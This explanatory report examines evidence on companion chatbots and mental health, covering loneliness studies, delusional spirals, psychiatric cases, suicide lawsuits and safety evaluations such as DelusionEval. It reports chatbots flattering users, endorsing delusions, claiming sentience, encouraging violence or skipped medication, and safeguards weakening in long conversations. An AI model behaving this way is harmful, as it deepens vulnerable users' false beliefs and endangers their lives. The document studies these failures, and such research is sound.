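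People in the trials also used chatbots far less than Dana does. Fang's trial required 140 minutes over four weeks, and Kirk's participants talked for roughly two to three and a half hours in total, an amount Dana reaches in two nights. If harm begins only at an hour or more a day, few people in these trials would have experienced it.

The trials mostly recruited people who would not otherwise have spent the month talking to a companion chatbot, whereas Zhang's survey followed people who had already chosen one. People who choose a companion may benefit more from it, or have fewer alternatives. They may also differ from other people in ways that lower their well-being with or without a chatbot, in which case the surveys would overstate any harm from chatbots.

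The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Talking to one may be better than sitting alone, no better than playing Wordle, and worse than texting a person. Kirk's trial compares a warm chatbot with a cold one, so its lack of a health effect does not mean that using either chatbot is as good as not using one.

For people who use chatbots a few minutes a day, I would put more weight on the trials, which give little reason to expect either lasting harm or a lasting cure for loneliness.

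 For months of heavy use, the surveys are almost the only evidence there is, and they point towards harm without establishing it.

### Who seems most at risk

Heavy voluntary use is the most consistent warning sign, since it was associated with worse outcomes in both Fang's trial and Zhang's survey. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially drawn to it. This trust and attraction may be early signs of dependence as much as causes of it.

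People with few others to turn to may be at particular risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. But they also have the most to gain from temporary relief from loneliness, so keeping them away from chatbots could also do harm.

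Guingrich and Graziano found that more and less vulnerable Replika users reported similar effects on their social lives. They compared 31 users who scored worse on loneliness, self-esteem and mental health with 47 who scored better. With so few people, only a large difference would have shown up. De Freitas suggests that teenagers and older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible to companions that seem to need looking after, including those that press users to stay when they say goodbye. Researchers have yet to test this.

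How close people feel to a chatbot is only weakly related to how lonely they are. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. The groups with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly between groups. People could also feel very close to an AI without believing that it had a mind, so reminding them that it is a machine may not weaken the bond.

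About three-quarters of the people in that sample had formed their connection with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. In Kirk's survey of British adults, a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 68% of them had used general-purpose chatbots. Safeguards that apply only to companion apps would therefore miss most of the people who use AI this way.

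## Can long conversations reinforce delusions?

Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for comfort may also start asking it what is true. Suppose Dana keeps seeing the same grey car on her street and wonders whether her ex-husband is having her watched. Her sister would probably say a neighbour has bought it, but a chatbot trained to please might say her instincts deserve attention.

Dana's worry is not yet a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of delusions in American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which is "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Dana would have a delusion if she met the car's owner, learned that he lived next door, and concluded that he was part of the plot. Her delusion would be persecutory, while others are grandiose, such as the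 belief that one has overturned physics.

Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, in which people may also hallucinate, think in a disorganised way or struggle to function. "AI psychosis" is a term from the press. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* notes that it isn't a formal diagnosis, and the university's psychiatrists prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open. Moore and colleagues use the term "AI delusions", because a delusion is a symptom people can have without a particular illness. Doctors treating these patients use existing diagnoses such as bipolar disorder.

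### Three possible roles for the chatbot

A chatbot might start a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might worsen an existing illness by strengthening a false belief or by keeping the person from sleep or treatment. Or it might affect only what the delusions are about, so that someone who would have become ill anyway has delusions about ChatGPT instead of television.

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) points out that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. A psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed in an "influencing machine", in one version connected to the bed by invisible wires. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can agree with a person's delusions about it.

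A psychiatrist trying to show that a chatbot started an illness would look for a patient who had no earlier symptoms and whose belief grew out of the conversation. If the chatbot worsened an existing illness, the symptoms should come first and then worsen in step with its replies. If it supplied only the subject of the delusion, the delusion should develop just as readily without its encouragement.

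In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. A vulnerable person isn't necessarily ill, so on this account it is hard to tell whether a chatbot started an illness or worsened one.

### How agreement can pass for evidence

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10% chance that her former husband is having her watched. She describes the car to her chatbot on five evenings, and each time it agrees that this sounds suspicious. She assumes that it is twice as likely to agree if she is right as if she is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

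odds after five replies = (10 ÷ 90) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 3.6 to 1

Odds of 3.6 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 78%. Dana has gone from a passing worry to near conviction without learning anything new about the car.

If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, its agreement was no evidence. Each 2 in the formula should have been a 1, and her belief should have stayed at 10%. An intermediate case may be more realistic. Suppose half the chatbot's replies agree automatically, and the other half agree two-thirds of the time if she is right and one-third of the time if she is wrong. The chatbot then agrees 83% of the time if she is right and 67% if she is wrong, so each reply should multiply her odds by only 1.25. Five replies would raise her belief to about 25%.

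Even that is too generous if Dana describes the same car every night, because five replies to the same story aren't five independent opinions. As she grows more certain, she will probably describe the car in more sinister terms, which gives the chatbot more to agree with. An exchange in which a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief in this way is called a delusional spiral.

### Does it help to know that chatbots flatter?

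Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this loop on a computer. The simulated user starts out 50% confident in each of two claims, one true and one false, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more she believes the false claim, the more often she voices it. The chatbot then receives two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim.

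In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. The user treats every reply as impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Each reply multiplies or divides her odds on the false claim by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of it once the replies supporting it outnumber those supporting the true claim by twelve. The researchers count that as a catastrophic spiral.

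They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became 99% sure of the false claim. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every level, so the falsehoods alone don't explain the result.

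Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer but didn't prevent them, because it could still choose which facts to present. When the user states the false claim, a randomly chosen fact supports her 40% of the time, but a chatbot that can pick the more agreeable of two facts can support her 64% of the time. For example, it could truthfully tell Dana that some people have their former wives followed.

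Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She starts with no idea how often it flatters and estimates this from its replies while she judges the claim. This protected her considerably, but not completely. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level they became rarer, because the flattery was obvious. She did worse with a chatbot restricted to true facts than with one that invented them, probably because selective truth is harder to spot than invention.

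Mathematically, if an informed user starts out 50% sure of a claim and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Real people have no such guarantee. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral.

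The simulation shows that flattery can produce false certainty even in someone who reasons perfectly from what she is told. It doesn't show how often this happens to people, who can check what they are told against friends, newspapers and what they see for themselves. Most people would also start out giving an outlandish idea much less than a 50% chance, which makes a spiral less likely.

### The chat logs of 19 people

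Moore and colleagues studied real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, using chat logs provided by the users or their families. Some participants answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

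Some of the spirals began with ordinary tasks. One participant was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a character, and fell in love with it. Another asked about physics, got a mistaken explanation, and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. A third believed the chatbot was sentient and showed it articles that contradicted this, but it dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered the truth.

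The researchers drew up a list of 28 behaviours, such as claiming to be sentient, after reading samples of the logs. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message with the three before it and scored how well it matched each behaviour. The table gives the average share of messages per participant, so that the longest logs don't dominate. (One person's log held 31% of all the messages.)

| Behaviour | Share of messages |
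|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% of the chatbot's |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of the chatbot's |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of the chatbot's |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of the user's |

The true rate of claims of grand significance may be much lower than 37.5%. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, most of them agreed with the AI on only 4 of the 13 messages it had marked as making such claims, compared with 13 of the 14 it had marked as claiming sentience.

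Conversations went on more than twice as long after messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point. Claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but romance may be more common in conversations that would have been long anyway. Their calculation also doesn't separate differences between people from differences between messages, so a few participants who had both long conversations and romantic ones could account for much of the pattern.

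The chatbot often followed the user's lead. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times higher than usual, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times higher.

The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which is close to the figure for discouragement.)

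These percentages are based on very few people, since only three participants sent five or more messages about suicide and only two sent that many about violence. The AI also scored the chatbot's replies, and when the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with its label on only 3 of the 10 replies it had marked as enabling violence. The worst replies did encourage violence, however. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

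### What people who report harm can and can't show

Everyone in this sample had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The sample is therefore good evidence that chatbots have endorsed delusions and of how they did it, but it can't show what share of users are affected, because people who stayed well had no reason to send in their logs.

It also can't show which of the chatbot's behaviors are dangerous. Suppose researchers collected logs from equally heavy users who never had a delusion, and found that the chatbot flattered them just as often. Flattery might still harm vulnerable people, but it would be useless as a warning sign. If the chatbot often claimed to be sentient in the harmed group's logs and rarely did in the other group's, those claims would be a much better warning sign.

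It is hard to tell from the logs whether these people were already ill. Moore and colleagues had no medical records, and only four participants gave their age or sex. According to the AI's scoring, 15 of the 19 mentioned having a mental disorder in at least five messages, but that count includes people who had diagnosed themselves, and some of the matches are probably wrong. The count gives some reason to doubt that most participants were free of mental health problems beforehand, but it doesn't show when those problems began.

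### Replaying the conversations with newer models

Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, so much of the same team tested whether newer models would do better. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) cut the transcripts of 18 users into overlapping excerpts of up to 20 messages. Software picked out excerpts in which the original chatbot had often shown one of 16 behaviours, and eight researchers checked them by hand. They kept up to 50 for each behaviour. This gave 677 in total but only 589 distinct excerpts, because some were used for more than one behaviour.

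Each test gives a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and asks it to reply. GPT-5.1 scores the reply for the behaviour being tested. The software discards the reply and returns to the original transcript for the next test, so every model faces the same situations. The drawback is that a model gets no credit for a sensible early reply that might have changed the rest of the conversation.

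The 16 behaviours fall into five groups: flattery, delusional content, claims of a relationship with the user, enabling harm and discouraging harm. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
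| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

The last row overstates the large improvement it shows for every model, because the researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbots behaved badly. GPT-4o itself endorsed delusions less than half as often when tested again. That retest is a fairer baseline than the original transcripts, and compared with it, GPT-5.4 is much better and Grok 4.20 is worse. The original chatbots may also have had system prompts or memories of earlier chats that the test leaves out.

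Newer and larger models weren't always safer. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a relationship with the user more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A small Qwen model endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of tests but discouraged self-harm in 5.7%, so a low score for delusions doesn't make a model safe for someone in crisis. Letting models reason before answering made little difference. In one case, a larger Qwen model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story, then answered the user as a loving being.

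The flattery scores are harder to interpret because they also count ordinary kindness. A small version of GPT-5.4 got the highest possible score for affirmation when it congratulated someone on 30 days without alcohol or drugs.

Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 behave worse. The researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch they tested. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For each 100 extra messages, delusional content rose by about 4 percentage points and claims about a relationship by about 6. These increases remained after the researchers accounted for how often the original chatbot had already behaved that way. They found no clear effect on flattery or enabling harm.

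A safety test that uses a single question could therefore miss much of the problem. However, the added messages came mostly from older chatbots that had already gone along with the delusion, and a conversation held entirely with GPT-5.4 might never reach that point. Memory could still carry an old delusion into a new chat, but the researchers didn't test this.

### What psychiatrists have reported

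Psychiatrists can supply some of the medical history that the chat logs lack. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report treating a woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who thought his brain had been rewired and perfected. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a teenager who believed online media were sending him coded messages. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a girl who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians after a chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers.

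| Patient | Earlier illness | Drugs and medication | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no psychosis or mania | Prescribed stimulant and antidepressant | A 36-hour "sleep deficit", then another sleepless night |
| Man in his 30s (Shah and Morrin) | None known | Magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol | About 5 hours in six nights |
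| Man, 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Social anxiety, then psychosis before his chatbot use increased | Prescribed antipsychotic | Not reported |
| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Anxiety and depressive symptoms, with mood disorders in the family | Energy drinks high in caffeine | None for about a week |

The 26-year-old's case comes closest to showing that a chatbot started an illness. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also described "digital resurrection tools" and told her "You're not crazy". Pierre and colleagues conclude from her chat logs that ChatGPT clearly helped her delusions form. Live Science quotes Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist not involved in the case, as saying that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

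Her delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The second episode fits the idea that the chatbot supplied only the subject matter of her delusions, although the first episode may have made her more vulnerable.

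Shah and Morrin think drugs are more likely than ChatGPT to have caused their patient's illness. He began talking to ChatGPT after he had taken them. It gave him some sensible advice, such as getting sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but it also told him that his brain was "finally unboxed". After he recovered, he gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he see a doctor.

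The girl's chat log went back three months before she reached hospital, so the chatbot's claims came well before the crisis. She probably also had a viral illness, and about two months later she had a depressive episode, after which doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Given her family history, she might have become ill without a chatbot.

Lost sleep makes all these histories harder to interpret. The girl said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot, and lack of sleep can help trigger mania. But mania also keeps people awake and makes them talkative, so long nights with a chatbot may be an early symptom. Dated chat logs alongside sleep records from a watch or phone could help show whether the late nights or the mania came first.

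The clearest harm in these reports is that chatbots interfered with treatment, which is harmful whatever caused the illness. The man in his 30s refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department, citing a chatbot's advice. The 19-year-old's chatbot, which he called Noah, agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to monthly injections and agreed with him to limit his chatbot use. His delusions weakened over about three months, though the injections may have helped more than the limits did.

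## What do the suicide and self-harm cases show?

Some of the people with delusions in Moore and colleagues' chat logs also told their chatbots that they were thinking of suicide. Most of what the public knows about such conversations comes from lawsuits, which families began filing against chatbot companies in October 2024.

A complaint gives one side's account. Chat logs and company emails are evidence, but each side quotes the parts that help it. A court makes a finding only after hearing both sides, and the chatbot cases have so far produced many allegations, some evidence and almost no findings. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so a family can win at that stage without having proved them.

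### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Florida boy, started using the companion app Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide about ten months later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Google had recently rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

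The complaint alleges that Sewell formed a romantic and sexualised attachment to a chatbot playing a character from a television series. Over those months he slept less, gave up basketball and got into trouble at school. His parents took him to a therapist and restricted his phone. According to the complaint, he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and it stayed in character instead of getting him help.

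Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred the claims. It made this argument in the first motion to dismiss in any of these suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design. She did not decide whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death.

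The two sides settled Garcia's case, so no court will decide that. Harrison Dupré dates the settlement to 2025, but Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over harm to minors, including the suicides of two teenagers. Companies sometimes settle even when the case against them is weak, so the agreement is little evidence of who was right. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer.

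### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT gradually moved from helping with homework into "the role of confidant and therapist", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

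The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nobody at the company intervened and the conversations continued. It also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. In an amended complaint, his parents allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules before he died, so that the model was supposed to keep talking to suicidal users instead of refusing. That change could have been reckless or well meant, since a refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to.

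OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the court, it argued that he had shown signs of suicide risk for years before he used the product, that he had got round its safeguards, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors. The answer also states that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to loved ones, crisis lines and other help, according to a passage quoted by AEI, an American think tank. (In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988.)

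Both counts come from the same conversations, and both could be accurate. A chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times in seven months and still respond dangerously on other occasions. The 1,275 mentions are also hard to interpret, because the total may include refusals and referrals to a crisis line. To judge the conversations fairly, people who don't know which side they are helping would need to classify the full transcripts.

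In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 others in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused them all until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adam's father opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

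A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside those rules. If courts agree, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which require showing that the company failed to take reasonable care.

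### Later suits over suicide, delusions and violence

Plaintiffs filed seven of the grouped cases on 6 November 2025. Their lawyers said OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Four of the cases concern people who died by suicide, and three concern people who survived, including Allan Brooks, who came to believe in a mathematical discovery that didn't exist.

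The most convenient summary of these cases is the plaintiffs' petition to group them, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes as partisan. The petition also gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The table combines the petition with later reports, and its middle column contains only allegations.

| Case | Allegation | Position in late 2026 |
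|---|---|---|
| Shamblin (23), Lacey (17), Enneking, Ceccanti (48) | ChatGPT contributed to their suicides | Grouped in San Francisco |
| Brooks (48), Madden (32), Irwin (30) | ChatGPT caused delusions | Grouped in San Francisco |
| Habib (15) | ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical ideas before his suicide | Grouped in San Francisco |
| Hill, Works | Months of manipulation led to psychosis | Filed in October, expected to join the group |
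| Adams estate | ChatGPT fed her son's paranoia before he killed her and himself | Grouped in San Francisco |
| Her son's estate | ChatGPT drove him to both deaths | Separate federal case, allowed to continue |
| Tumbler Ridge families (seven suits) | OpenAI flagged the shooter's account but did not report it | Filed in federal court in April |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the attack | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss it |

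The Habib family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, OpenAI could not easily argue, as it has against the Raines, that the boy was already at risk. But teenagers can hide distress from their families, and the claim comes from a lawyers' press release, not a medical history. By contrast, the plaintiff described in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) has bipolar disorder. He says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. A court would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from that of his illness.

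The suits over violence also raise the question of what a company owes to people who never used its chatbot. In the Adams case, Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate is suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions and directed them at her. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the son's estate pursue its own case, without ruling on what ChatGPT had done. He allowed it only because the state case might not resolve all of that estate's claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

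Michigan Public (2026) reported that families of the people killed and injured in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, claim OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". If the company's records confirm this, OpenAI will find it hard to claim ignorance in that case, though a flag doesn't show how serious or specific the messages were. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation into the same shooting. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and maintains that ChatGPT gave only factual answers.

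Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe. They also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human feeling as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. A state suing over false safety claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so these cases could succeed without answering that question for the families.

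The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how often chatbots harm people. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge at a July hearing, when there were about two dozen suits, to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Law firms now advertise for such clients, as AEI points out, so the number would probably rise even if the harm did not. It could also greatly understate the harm, since many families will never see the chat logs.

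### What the complaints have in common

Several complaints allege that safeguards weakened as conversations went on. OpenAI has come closer to conceding this than any other allegation. On the day the Raines sued, it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI was describing its product in general, so the admission doesn't establish what happened to Adam, but it does make it harder to argue that later failures of this kind were unforeseeable.

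The complaints also allege that chatbots come between users and their families. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family see his distress, and the petition in the grouped cases describes a design "capable of supplanting human relationships". OpenAI has made no comparable concession on this point and replies directly with its count of more than 100 referrals. That count doesn't fully answer the charge, because one message telling a teenager to keep a secret could matter more to him than dozens of standard referrals. Only the transcripts can show whether ChatGPT sent such a message, and in what context.

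Another common allegation is that the chatbot validated despair when it should have questioned it. OpenAI has admitted that its GPT-4o update of late April 2025 validated users' doubts and fuelled negative emotions. The update can't explain Adam's death, which came two weeks before the company finished releasing it. If his parents are right, the fault was already in the earlier version, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update. The update may be more relevant to some later cases, though it was fully live for only a few days.

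Finally, the complaints allege that no human took over. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to a reviewer, since its software already blocked requests for copyrighted material. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026, alleges he notified OpenAI about suicide four times in 2025 and got no response.

In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although human reviewers could refer imminent threats to other people. So the company admits there was no such handover but does not accept that this was a fault. Its reason has some merit, because a user who expects a police visit may stop confiding in anyone, and software that scans millions of conversations will raise many false alarms. But a company can do something short of calling the police, such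 as offering to connect the user to a trained counsellor. And if Hebert's account is accurate, the company did not answer someone who had contacted it himself, and privacy is a weak reason for that.

### Testing how chatbots respond

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies without waiting for a court. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinical experts sort them into five levels of risk. A very low-risk question might ask for national statistics, while answers to the higher-risk questions could help someone hurt themselves. The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly.

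The three chatbots did well at the extremes of risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions, and none of the three ever answered a very high-risk one directly. They did not reliably distinguish among the intermediate risk levels. ChatGPT answered 78% of the high-risk questions directly and Claude 69%, compared with 20% for Gemini. But Gemini also often declined to answer harmless factual questions.

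Much of the difficulty is probably in the middle, because people don't always say plainly that they are in crisis. If Dana wrote that she was tired of being a burden to everyone, she might be venting after a bad day or she might be in danger. A good reply would ask her which. A chatbot could not get credit for asking in McBain's test, because the test used single questions with no history and scored only whether the chatbot answered.

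In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a conversation. They sent 29 chatbots, including mental health apps, a series of messages that expressed increasing risk. None met the researchers' full standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 were inadequate. A common fault was failing to give the right emergency number, which a developer could fix without improving the model's judgement.

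These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and companies report that later ones do better. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By their ratings, an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics they rated, the experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so professionals often differ about what a good reply is. OpenAI also chose the experts, the conversations and the standard for rating replies.

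Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) shows how much the result depends on the kind of test. The table gives the share of appropriate replies from two versions of Claude released about four months apart.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A staged conversation of several messages | 56% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% | 70% |

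The two versions look almost equally safe on single messages, but the older one failed about half the time or more in the other tests. These cases were deliberately hard, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, and the company was testing its own product. Still, a single-message score of 97% evidently gives little assurance about the long, intimate conversations that the lawsuits describe.

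*DelusionEval* is the best comparison for 2026 models. In its tests, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm far more often than GPT-4o did, while the other leading models improved less. GPT-5.4 replied worse after longer conversation histories, which suggests that the weakness OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 has shrunk but not disappeared. An AI model scored the *DelusionEval* replies, whereas clinicians took part in the McBain and OpenAI tests. None of these tests measured what happened to people afterwards.

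### People who say a chatbot saved them

Some users report the opposite of what the lawsuits allege. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty (3%) reported that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The students were lonelier than is typical, and many used Replika as a friend or a kind of therapist. The result is plausible because Replika is available at any hour, and someone ashamed of suicidal thoughts may find it easier to confide in a machine than in a person.

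The survey can't show that Replika prevented any deaths. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and a student who felt better after a conversation can't know what would have happened without it. The survey also reached only current users, so it missed anyone who had died or had quit because Replika made them feel worse.

The lawsuits are also a skewed sample, but toward harm. They come from people who were harmed and from families who lost someone, while people a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. Comparing the 30 grateful students with the 33 lawsuits therefore can't establish whether chatbots do more good or harm, because neither number counts everyone a chatbot helped or harmed. Both kinds of account can also be true of the same product, or even of the same user in different months. A chatbot might comfort a student through one bad night but, in a much longer conversation, agree with him that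 things are hopeless.

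## Why is it hard to show what chatbots cause?

Counting everyone a chatbot has helped or harmed would require seeing the conversations of people who never sue and never answer a survey, and only the companies can do that. The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and cover the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million when the estimates came out in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026.

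| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
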